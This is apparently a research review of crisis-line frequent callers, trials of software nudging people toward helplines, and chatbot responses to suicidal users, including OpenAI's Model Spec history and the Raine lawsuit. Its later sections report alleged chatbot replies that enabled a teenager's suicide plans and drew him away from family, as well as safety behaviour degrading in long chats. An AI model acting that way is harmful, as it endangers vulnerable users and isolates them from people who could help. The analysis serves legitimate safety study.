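Lifeline ran its own larger project from April to November 2024. Nine paid supporters took calls only from a group of 874 frequent callers. They could depart from the usual script, which assumes the caller is ringing for the first time. Callers were five times less likely to ring back within ten minutes after speaking to one of the nine than after speaking to other staff. This suggests some repeat calls happen because the previous one went badly, but the supporters handled only 3% of the group's calls, and those calls may not have been typical. The project also tried brief, solution-focused counselling, which did not suit most of the callers.

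The part closest to the Pirkis model was a four-week programme in which the same supporter rang each participant twice a week. Participants' own calls to Lifeline fell from 65 to 30 in 30 days. Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the fall the programme caused. People qualify for such a programme when they are ringing a lot, and many would soon have rung less anyway. On the American line, 45% of one month's frequent callers made fewer than 30 calls the next month, in some cases because the line had limited them. The supporters also chose whom to invite, and only 16 people completed the programme.

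Lifeline Australia's *Lifeline Calls You* summarises feedback from participants, one of whom said that regular calls and "not having to go over my whole backstory meant the world". Most thought four weeks was the right length, and the ending went well because they had known the date from the start. Two felt obliged to stay in the programme although it was not what they wanted.

The programme never restricted anyone's access to the main line. It added scheduled calls and let people ring the main line less often if they needed it less. It therefore provides some evidence for having a familiar supporter, agreed times and a known end date, but none on enforced tapering or shared plans with a GP. Lifeline began taking people into a follow-on programme in November 2025. *Lifeline calls you*, Lifeline Australia's page for prospective participants, describes the same schedule of two calls a week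 for four weeks, each up to 45 minutes long.

The project also changed how Lifeline saw frequent callers. Its chief executive, Colin Seery, wrote that Lifeline had once discussed whether they were a problem to solve, but now regarded listening to them as suicide prevention, even when listening did not reduce their need to call again.

### A listener with no queue

Much of the case for limiting calls is that other people are waiting, but nobody has to wait for a chatbot. A company that restricts a distressed user's conversations, as Character.AI has done with time limits, therefore has to justify the restriction as good for that user. There is very little evidence from crisis lines that limits help the caller.

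The argument about reinforcement, however, applies more strongly to software. Lifeline's callers had to wait on hold, stop after half an hour and put up with the occasional brusque counsellor. A chatbot presents none of these obstacles, and a user who dislikes a reply can open a new chat more easily than a caller can ring back. People may not come to rely on software as they do on a human voice, but the Australian research gives no reason to assume that they won't.

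Tapering would be awkward for a chatbot to copy because, in the model that Pirkis and colleagues proposed, the exception for acute crises depends on a second service, the ordinary line, being open at all hours. If a chatbot stopped answering on most nights except in an emergency, the man who says his family "would be better off" without him would have to convince it that he was in one. Some users would learn to exaggerate, and others would give up. In a gentler version, based on Lifeline's 2024 programme, the chatbot would agree with him on two evenings a week to work on how he is coping and would still answer whenever he writes.

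Developers also decide whether the chatbot remembers him. By default, crisis lines mostly don't recognise repeat callers, although Lifeline Australia can identify phone numbers that ring regularly. Without memory, a chatbot would treat the man's twentieth night like his first, asking the same questions and offering the same number. Mishara and Côté similarly criticise counsellors for handling problems that have lasted for years as though they were new emergencies. A chatbot that remembered him could ask whether he ever rang his sister and point out that he has come back every night for three weeks.

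Being remembered also makes people more attached. Mishara and colleagues warn that assigning one helper to a caller may foster dependency, and a chatbot that knows a user's whole history is in effect one helper who is always available. Lifeline's supporters, by contrast, left after four weeks, on a date everyone knew. LifeLine International advises lines to get a caller's consent before storing personal details. Consent seems at least as important when a company keeps months of someone's suicidal thoughts.

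Mishara and colleagues conclude that frequent callers are at least as suicidal as other callers. A long history can still mislead a counsellor or a model, because the twentieth bad night may look routine after nineteen that passed. Mishara and Côté want counsellors to make at least a brief check of suicide risk on every call.

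## Trials of software that encourages people to contact a helpline

Most people in crisis never ring a helpline. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) cites a national American survey in which only about 5% of people in serious distress had used the 988 helpline. Search engines, social media sites and chatbots show helpline numbers to people who mention suicide, so it matters whether those people use them.

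A referral can succeed in four senses: the man in the example says he will probably ring, he taps the link, he gets through to a counsellor, or he is safer or less distressed afterwards. Software can record the first two within seconds. The other two are much harder to measure, especially when the helpline is anonymous, and few of the studies below did so.

### Helpline notices in search results

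Around 2010, search engine companies began adding a notice with a helpline's number to the results of suicide-related searches. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined what people did after seeing one, using ten months of Bing searches from the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Yom-Tov worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing. Of the people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% later searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

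Cheng and Yom-Tov also had a rough comparison group, because in Hong Kong and Taiwan Google displayed the notices and Bing did not. Users of the two search engines did not differ significantly in how often they searched about suicide again or looked for prevention services. They concluded that the notices do no harm and that any benefit to later searches is small, but they still recommended showing the notices.

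Searches are a poor measure of calls, because someone can dial the number without clicking on anything, and people may stop searching for bad reasons as well as good ones. According to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, nobody seemed to have published data on how Google's notices affect helpline use. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) mentions American reports that the notices increased calls by 10% in some cases.

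Onie and colleagues counted calls to a helpline, but they tested an advertisement rather than software. For 16 days in 2019, Google showed their ad for the American hotline to people searching for suicide-related terms. The ad appeared 16,505 times and drew 664 clicks, which led to 101 calls. About 15% of clicks and 0.6% of appearances resulted in a call. The campaign was cheap, at $13.57 a call. But the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the callers would have called anyway, and the figures don't show how many reached a counsellor.

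A second campaign, in Australia, advertised a website with recovery stories and links to helplines. People who had searched for help clicked on 6.3% of the ads they saw. Those whose searches explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts seemed to need the ads most, but they clicked on only 3.5%.

The searchers in both campaigns had probably also seen the official notice at the top of the page. Onie and colleagues suggest that some skipped it because of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a banner on a web page. If a chatbot ends every reply with the same block of phone numbers, its users could learn to skip those too.

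Referrals by trained people often fail too. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* lists a study by Gould's team in which 44% of callers whom Lifeline counsellors referred to mental health care later used it.

### Asking what is stopping the person

In a barrier reduction intervention, the software has a short exchange with the person as well as giving them a helpline's phone number. It first confirms that they are in distress, then offers a crisis service and asks how likely they are to use it. If they are reluctant, it asks what is stopping them, usually with a menu of common worries. It answers the worry they choose in a few sentences and encourages them again to make contact.

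Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock introduced the idea in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019) and tested it in an app called Koko. A Koko user who feared that a helpline would call the police could tap on that worry and read that such rescues happen in fewer than 1% of cases. The user would also read that the worry was reasonable and that other users shared it.

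This method suits worries based on factual mistakes. When the team asked Koko users why they had avoided crisis services, one of the most common answers was that they were not really in danger and could manage alone. The researchers left that answer off the software's menu because the software could not know whether the person was wrong, and being told they were wrong might have felt dismissive.

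#### The Koko trials

Koko was a peer-support app where users described a stressful situation and strangers suggested other ways of looking at it. Users in a separate survey had an average age of 18. In August and September 2017, the company randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. Classifiers then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators deciding the doubtful cases. The trial compared the 775 who had the new version with the 805 who did not.

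Both groups saw a list of crisis services. The control group then went back to the app, while the treatment group got a further question, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" 21.8% answered "very likely", and the rest saw the menu of worries. The most common choice was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police (42.5%), having thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%), distrusting professionals (19.7%) and having no phone (13.7%).

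Koko later asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services, and the typical reply came about 11 hours after the referral. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said yes, or one extra person for every 11 who got the intervention. But 58.7% of the sample never answered. Counting them all as not having used a service lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23. Both differences are statistically significant.

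The effect did not vary with whether people had suicidal thoughts, a plan or a past attempt, or with their level of risk or type of crisis. These subgroups were small, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

The cause of the effect is harder to identify. The control group was not asked how likely they were to use a service, and that question alone may have prompted some people in the other group to act. The content of the messages is a less obvious explanation, because neither the worry a person chose nor the number of messages they read was related to whether they used a service.

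The outcome is also self-reported and hard to interpret. Among people who had told Koko they weren't in crisis and later answered the follow-up, 40.7% said they had tried a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some had denied a real crisis, but it could equally mean that some people counted opening a link just to look as trying a service. About 5% of each group said they had used a suicide hotline, while three or four times as many named the text-message service Crisis Text Line. Morris co-founded Koko, which was then a for-profit company.

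A second Koko trial produced a far larger difference. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) studied people whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis. Half got the 988 number, and half got a one-minute interactive exercise. Of those who did the exercise, 78.0% reported using the resources they were given, compared with 38.6% of those who got the number. The question was about "resources" in general, so the 78.0% is not the share who called 988.

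Cohen and colleagues also asked how people felt, which almost none of the other studies did. Ten minutes later, hopelessness had fallen about a third of a standard deviation further in the group that did the exercise. This short-term benefit is modest, and it may have come from the exercise itself rather than from contact with a helpline.

#### The Dutch trial

The Dutch national helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention, has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website, and about 3,800 people complete it each month. Around 70% score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

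In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tested whether Koko's method would help. In late 2022 they randomised 1,222 people aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read the helpline's general advice, while the treatment group read a message written for the reason they had chosen, with a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors. At the end, everyone could press a button marked "exit" or "helpline".

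The tailored message did not lead more people to press the helpline button.

| Pressed the helpline button | Tailored message | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who finished | 33.1% of 369 | 35.7% of 403 |
| Men | 33% of 105 | 35% of 139 |
| People aged 40 to 69 | 32% of 75 | 27% of 97 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the whole group, the odds ratio was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18), which is consistent with anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 4. In the trial's protocol, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) had planned for a gain of 10 points, based on the Koko result. Although 36.8% of participants left before the end, using statistical estimates for the missing answers did not change the main result.

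The tailored message made people say they were more likely to contact the helpline. Both groups started at about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and the treatment group finished at 2.78 and the control group at 2.55. Middle-aged people and men showed similar gains, but the gain among men disappeared in the analysis that filled in missing answers. People who got the tailored message were also slightly more satisfied with the self-test.

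The two trials may not contradict each other. The Dutch team recorded immediate clicks, while Koko asked participants about the following half-day. Some of the Dutch participants may have rung later, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check. People in the Koko trial were also using an app for something else, whereas the Dutch participants had already found a suicide helpline's website and decided not to contact the helpline.

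In the Dutch trial, both groups had to think about what was stopping them, so the comparison tested only the tailored answer, which made no difference to clicks. In the Koko trial, only the treatment group got any questions. Together the results fit the idea that asking helps and that a prepared answer adds little. About a third of both Dutch groups pressed the helpline button, well above the usual rate of under 10%. But the participants had volunteered for a study and had only two buttons to choose from, so the idea remains a guess until someone tests the question by itself.

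### People who have already tried a helpline

Coppersmith and colleagues, who included Jaroszewski and Nock, adapted the Koko intervention for people with recurring suicidal thoughts. They recruited 74 American adults who had thought about suicide in the past week and sent them up to six short surveys a day for two weeks. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, a tool called ResourceBot appeared on their phone, at most once a day. It followed the same steps as the Koko intervention, using pictures and very short messages.

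ResourceBot appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and responded 87% of the time. An hour later, the researchers asked whether they had used a crisis service, and all 165 answers were no. In a separate daily survey, participants reported one call to a crisis line during the study, one visit to group therapy, and one use of a service that the participant could not remember.

People's most common reasons for not using a service were that it would not help (46% of answers) and that they had handled things alone (42%). When ResourceBot asked people whether they would prefer to call or text a service, they chose texting 81 times and calling 19 times.

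This was a small study without a control group, and an hour is a short time in which to make a call. The threshold was low, so many participants may have thought their distress did not justify one, but responses were much the same when intent was high. The study also gives reason not to treat engagement with a crisis tool as a sign that people got help.

Many of these participants doubted crisis lines before the study began. The 25 who had called one rated its helpfulness 1.12 out of 5 on average. By contrast, nearly 98% of the callers who agreed to Gould's 2025 interviews said their call had helped. In the Dutch pilot survey, too, the most common objection was that talking to a counsellor would do no good, and some people added that they had already had professional help.

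Barrier reduction offers little to someone who doesn't want to call because they remember a bad call. Facts can correct a false belief about the police, but someone who remembers being rushed off the phone may not be mistaken about anything. A better response might be to ask what went wrong and suggest something different, such as a text service or a person they know. Coppersmith and colleagues propose offering coping skills and other kinds of support alongside crisis lines.

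### Rehearsing the call

All of these tools reach people during a crisis, whereas Crisis Line Facilitation prepares them beforehand. It began in the US veterans' health system and takes one session of about an hour. A clinician and the patient discuss a past suicidal crisis, what 988 does, and what would make the patient more or less likely to use it. Then they call the line together for practice and discuss how it went.

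*Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement* (Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies of a session that includes a practice call to a helpline. Participants in those studies felt more confident about calling and reported fewer suicide attempts afterwards. The paper's own study interviewed three patients and seven staff at one public mental health service about adapting the session for people with schizophrenia and related disorders, but did not test it. The staff liked the practice call because many people are afraid of not knowing what will happen when someone picks up. One staff member said that there are signs for 988 all over the area, but people may not know what the number is.

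A chatbot could use some of this when the man in the example is calmer. It could describe how a call usually begins, help him write his first sentence, and suggest that he save the number. These steps would also give him options besides calling now or refusing.

### What language models do when the user says no

Koko's intervention and ResourceBot used fixed menus and prepared text. A language model could ask an open question and respond to an answer that fits no menu. No published trial seems to have randomised people in crisis to a model that does this. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda from August 2026, describes the approach as untested for young people, who may also worry that a service will tell their parents. It calls the barrier reduction trials promising, which Koko's results support but the Dutch results do not.

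Current chatbots rarely do this. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, each beginning with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times, with replies such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". This reply resembles the most common worry on Koko's menu.

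Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the user's first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. The chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies after a refusal, but asked what was getting in the way in only 173 (2.0%) of them. Chatbots that kept recommending help mostly repeated the referral, while those that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. This might be how a chatbot starts to become a substitute confidant.

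In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer one gave up sooner. They do not treat this as clearly worse, since nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Gemini 3.7 Flash seldom asked whether the user was safe once the subject had changed. A real person might soften or explain a refusal, but the script never did, and the tests left out any instructions or safety systems that companies add to their apps. The study shows what the models write, but it is unknown whether any of it leads a person to seek help.

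A model that asked users about barriers to calling would need to answer their concerns honestly. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who use language models for mental health support, one participant worried that calling 988 could bring the police to the door and said the line had once checked their location. Koko's figure of under 1% is an average over all cases, and it is least accurate for the people in most danger. In Gould's 2016 study, helpers sent emergency services without consent on about a quarter of the calls they judged to involve imminent risk. A truthful reply would tell the user that most calls end without the police, that counsellors try to get the caller's agreement first, and that they may act without it if they believe the caller is about to die. Some people would decide against calling after hearing this, but those who called would understand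 the risk.

Another approach is to have the helper call the user. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a test of this with Sona, a generative AI wellness chatbot. The system alerted clinicians when a participant reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire, and in the second phase also when they did so in conversation. The clinicians then tried to contact the participant. They reached 25 of 81 people (31%) in the first phase and 73 of 172 (42.4%) in the second, when they could also send text messages. Most people were not reached, even though they had known in advance that someone might contact them and the clinicians began trying after about 11 minutes on average. The study had no control group and did not establish whether the contact left anyone better off.

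## ChatGPT: from refusing to staying in the conversation

The tools in those trials reached from a few dozen to a few thousand people, whereas a change in ChatGPT's instructions affects everyone who writes to it in a crisis.

OpenAI publishes many of those instructions in its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. It has released successive versions since 2024, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still calls the document its formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec is now central to a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI once made the chatbot refuse to talk about suicide and dropped that protection to keep people talking.

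### The written policy, version by version

In their *First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025), Matthew and Maria Raine say that OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide from July 2022, told it in May 2024 to keep talking instead, and loosened the rules again in February 2025. They filed the complaint on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). OpenAI's documents support part of the Raines' account.

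| Version | On harmful help | On continuing to talk |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Nothing in the passage the Raines reproduce |
| May 2024 Spec | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm" (a rule) | Should not change or quit the conversation (a default) |
| February 2025 Spec | Same ban, at the highest level of authority | Should never change or quit the conversation (a lower level) |
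| October 2025 Spec | Same ban, with more attention to indirect signs of risk | Same instruction, plus support for real-world relationships |

The 2022 guidelines are narrower than the Raines allege. They told the people preparing ChatGPT's training material to answer requests for inappropriate content with a refusal such as "I can't answer that", including requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A request for a suicide method fits that description. The man in the example, who says his family would be better off without him, has not requested such content. Early ChatGPT may still have turned people like him away as a side effect of its training to refuse dangerous requests, but the guidelines do not show how often this happened.

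OpenAI did change its approach in May 2024. Its *Model Spec* (2024) asked the model to give people in crisis space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, and said it "should not change or quit the conversation". The document ranks the ban on enabling self-harm above staying in the conversation, contrary to the Raines' allegation that it made engagement the primary directive. The ban is a rule that neither users nor the developers who build apps on the model can override, but they can change the default of staying in the conversation. A company that built a homework app on the model could therefore have told it to end such chats, but not to discuss methods of self-harm.

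It is also unclear when the new policy reached users. OpenAI planned to give the Spec to researchers and to the workers who prepare training data, as a guide for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce more of the kind they rate highly. The company published the Spec in May 2024, five days before launching the model GPT-4o, and said that month that it had not yet used the document this way, although parts came from guidance it had already used. Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, four months after OpenAI published the instruction not to quit.

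The allegation about February 2025 is the weakest of the three. The Raines are right that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), as revised that month, left self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and put it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. They say this section required the model only to "try" to prevent imminent harm. But in the same section, OpenAI repeated that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm, and it marked a sample reply that listed methods as a violation. Elsewhere in their complaint, the Raines acknowledge that the ban was still there.

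They also argue that the two instructions contradict each other, because a model cannot keep talking about suicide without reinforcing it. OpenAI's sample replies suggest a way to do both. When a user asks for a suicide method, the model declines, gives the 988 number, urges the person to contact someone they trust and offers to keep listening. In two of the replies that OpenAI marks as violations, the model withdraws. In one, it makes a cold referral, saying it is not a therapist and pointing to a crisis line. In the other, it says it isn't comfortable with the subject and proposes a different one.

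When a user writes that they might kill themselves, OpenAI's approved reply expresses sympathy, suggests talking to someone trusted and gives two crisis numbers. Its weakness is that it contains no question, whereas a crisis counsellor would ask whether the person was thinking of acting on the thought that night. The Raines attribute the omission to a rule against asking users to clarify their intent, but in the February text that rule is in the passage on illicit behaviour, such as building a bomb, and nothing in the guidance on self-harm forbids the counsellor's question.

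The documents do not explain why OpenAI made the change. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that the company made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". OpenAI could also have written the instruction out of concern about leaving suicidal people alone, or for both reasons. Settling this would take internal records from the time.

### The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death

According to the complaint, Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. By late autumn 2024 he was confiding in it about numbness and anxiety, and then about suicide. His use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. Fortune (2025) reported that he mentioned suicide 213 times and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. The Raines allege that the company never stopped a conversation in response.

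They make two further allegations, which bear most directly on how a chatbot should respond to a crisis. The first is that ChatGPT gave their son information that could help in a suicide attempt and validated his plans. The second is that it drew him away from people who might have helped. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would try to stop him, it allegedly urged him not to leave it and asked him to make their conversation the first place where someone really saw him.

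Both sides accept that ChatGPT sometimes pointed him to help, but they disagree about how often. Fortune reported that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and the Raines allege that it frequently gave no warning, even at the start of an exchange. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over the full chat history, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use. The Raines' own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was about 11.

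OpenAI cites the hundred referrals in its defence, but they are also evidence against relying on referrals. If the figure is right, months of repeated advice to seek help did not get him to someone who could keep him safe. His death, like that of Sophie Rottenberg, whom ChatGPT also told about 988, cannot show how referrals affect most people, but it does show that a company can record many referrals for someone who remains in danger.

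#### Refusing the harmful part

The Raines think the underlying mistake was having ChatGPT stay in the conversation. They want OpenAI to bring back what they call the bright-line rule against engaging on self-harm. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they also asked for age verification and parental controls, and for conversations to end automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up.

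If the complaint's allegations about ChatGPT's replies are all true, those replies broke the written policy in force at the time, because giving someone information for a suicide attempt is enabling self-harm. A chatbot could have followed the instruction not to quit without doing anything the complaint describes, if it had never given such help and had kept asking which family member the user could tell. The allegations therefore make a strong case against giving harmful help and discouraging contact with family, but they are much less useful for deciding whether ChatGPT should have stayed in the conversation.

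To show that OpenAI can stop a conversation, the family cites ChatGPT declining to reproduce a copyrighted book, and declining to make an image of a public figure while offering to help with something else. But in the image example, ChatGPT refused one request and continued the conversation, which is what OpenAI's policy called for when someone asked about suicide methods.

Their better argument is about reliability. If a model is told never to leave, the user's safety depends on its worst reply, and a longer conversation gives it more chances to produce a harmful one. If OpenAI knew that its safeguards weakened as conversations grew, then telling ChatGPT to keep going exposed people to the conditions in which it was least safe. Ending the chat would at least limit that exposure, but it would also leave someone alone just after they had mentioned a method, which may be when they are in most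 danger.

Clinicians disagree about this too. The Raines cite a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians wanted ChatGPT to answer any suicidal thought immediately with a message that it "cannot provide the support you need", followed by advice to contact someone trusted or 988. OpenAI marks a similar reply, about not being a therapist, as a violation. The clinicians' message opens by turning the person away, though it does not rule out talking further.

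#### Where the case stands

The family first sued on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the case the first of its kind against the company. The amended complaint includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. TIME reported that the family wants a jury trial and that its lawyers would have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. According to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics of the new allegations but said it continually refines its systems to protect users.

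On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court's order on the petition (2026) lists Raine as one of the twelve. Not all of the cases concern a death. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and contributed to users' psychological decline, as well as claims that it endorsed suicidal thoughts. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

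Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that four more private suits were filed in San Francisco on 14 October and that the lawyers expected them to join the group. On the same day, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits, accusing OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states are set to consider many of the same claims. None of these suits settled whether the Raines' allegations are true.

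### Why long conversations are harder

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. In a passage the amended complaint quotes at length, the company conceded that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that over a long conversation "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

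The Raines support this with test results from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, the model that followed GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 100% on withholding instructions for self-harm when testers made a single harmful request, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The second test may also have used harder requests, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results show that a perfect score on single requests was a poor guide to how the model would behave in the kind of conversation Raine was having.

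OpenAI did not explain the mechanism in detail. A language model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as fits. At the first message, the model has little to draw on beyond its training. By the three-hundredth, the user and the chatbot may have spent hours in an intimate, accepting tone, which makes another reply in that tone more likely. If developers train the model mostly on short examples, its training will also include few examples of stopping this drift.

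Longer conversations would be riskier even if the model never drifted, because each reply is another chance to fail. If a model gave a safe reply 99.9% of the time (an invented figure) and its failures were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be about 1% over 10 replies and about 26% over 300. The Raines allege that their son sent more than 300 messages in a single day in his last weeks. The people who talk to a chatbot most about suicide are the most likely to get one of its rare unsafe replies, and they may also trust it most.

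A long history also changes what a message means. An ordinary factual question can be alarming from someone who wrote about wanting to die an hour earlier, or in a different chat the previous week. Software that checks messages one at a time will miss this. To catch it, the model needs to take earlier warnings into account. This is a different problem from drift, which is fixed by making the model keep to its rules as the conversation grows. OpenAI worked mainly on drift in 2025 and put more effort into accounting for earlier warnings in 2026.

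### The October 2025 retraining

In the weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious. On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted in the complaint that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health and could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases. On 27 October, OpenAI published the results of retraining ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5.

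More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians that OpenAI had built, whose members have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, while others rated the replies of different models or advised on the overall approach. OpenAI turned this work into detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies for each kind of sensitive conversation. It used the guides to train and test the model.

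OpenAI wanted the model to recognise distress more reliably, calm the conversation, and guide people towards professional care or family and friends. It also made changes outside the model. It expanded access to crisis lines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), revised that October alongside the retraining, calls for a supportive, safety-minded reply even when nobody has mentioned suicide outright. It describes a user who writes that maybe everyone would be better off if the user went away for good, which is almost what the man in the example says. The revision kept the instruction never to change or quit the conversation.

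OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the risks it tests for before releasing a model. It considers reliance worrying when a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That definition covers much of what makes a substitute confidant dangerous. OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in about 0.03% of messages. The Spec forbids any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human contact, and ChatGPT's alleged remark about Raine's brother would clearly break that rule.

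The company reported three kinds of result.

| Subject | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Estimated fall in non-compliant answers in real use | Compliant answers in automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 answers) | 65% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 answers) | about 80% | 50% and 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 39% (677 answers) | 65% | 27% and 92% |

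The clinicians' ratings are the most informative, because people with relevant training judged the actual answers. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case. But OpenAI published only the relative change, which doesn't show how often a user in crisis would still get an undesired answer. A 52% drop could mean that undesired answers fell from 40% to about 19%, or from 4% to about 2%.

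The estimates from real use compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. They depend on the same uncertain detection as OpenAI's estimates of how many users are at risk. For suicide and self-harm, the 65% also reflects other safeguards OpenAI introduced at the same time, so the retraining may not account for all of it.

OpenAI's automated tests used more than 1,000 conversations on each subject, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The 9% of answers that still failed on suicide and self-harm therefore overstates the failure rate in everyday use. But the scores may also make the model look better than it is. The automated grader applied the same taxonomies that OpenAI had used in training, so training could improve the model's scores more than it improved clinicians' ratings. On emotional reliance, non-compliant answers fell from 50% to 3% in the automated test, a drop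 of 94%, while clinicians saw 42% fewer undesired answers. The two tests used different baselines and material, but the clinicians compared the new model with an older one, so their test might have been expected to show a larger improvement.

OpenAI also built a set of long conversations from real situations, again chosen because its models were likely to fail in them, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It did not say whether the figure was a percentage of replies or of whole conversations, which matters greatly because a conversation can run to hundreds of replies.

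OpenAI chose the test conversations, wrote the standards, recruited the clinicians and reported the results. That does not make the figures wrong, and few other companies have published as much. The clinicians disagreed with one another on roughly a quarter of answers, so any score depends partly on whose judgement the company adopted. All three measures assess only the text of the reply, not whether anyone rang a crisis line or told a friend after reading it.

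### Changes since the retraining

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*). Until then, the Spec's self-harm passages had no separate guidance for users of Raine's age.

The larger change came in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to notice warning signs that build up gradually and to interpret later requests in light of them. The model was meant to decline the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest where it safely could, an approach OpenAI calls safe completion.

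OpenAI introduced safety summaries for risks that span separate chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them only when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. The company keeps the notes for a limited time, separate from the memory that personalises ordinary chats. If the man in the example opened a new conversation a week later and asked a question that would be harmless from anyone else, ChatGPT could consider what he had written before.

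OpenAI designed the notes mainly to make ChatGPT more careful, rather than to help it follow up on how someone is coping. The notes can also be wrong. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If someone had been writing about a character in a novel, a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat them as suicidal.

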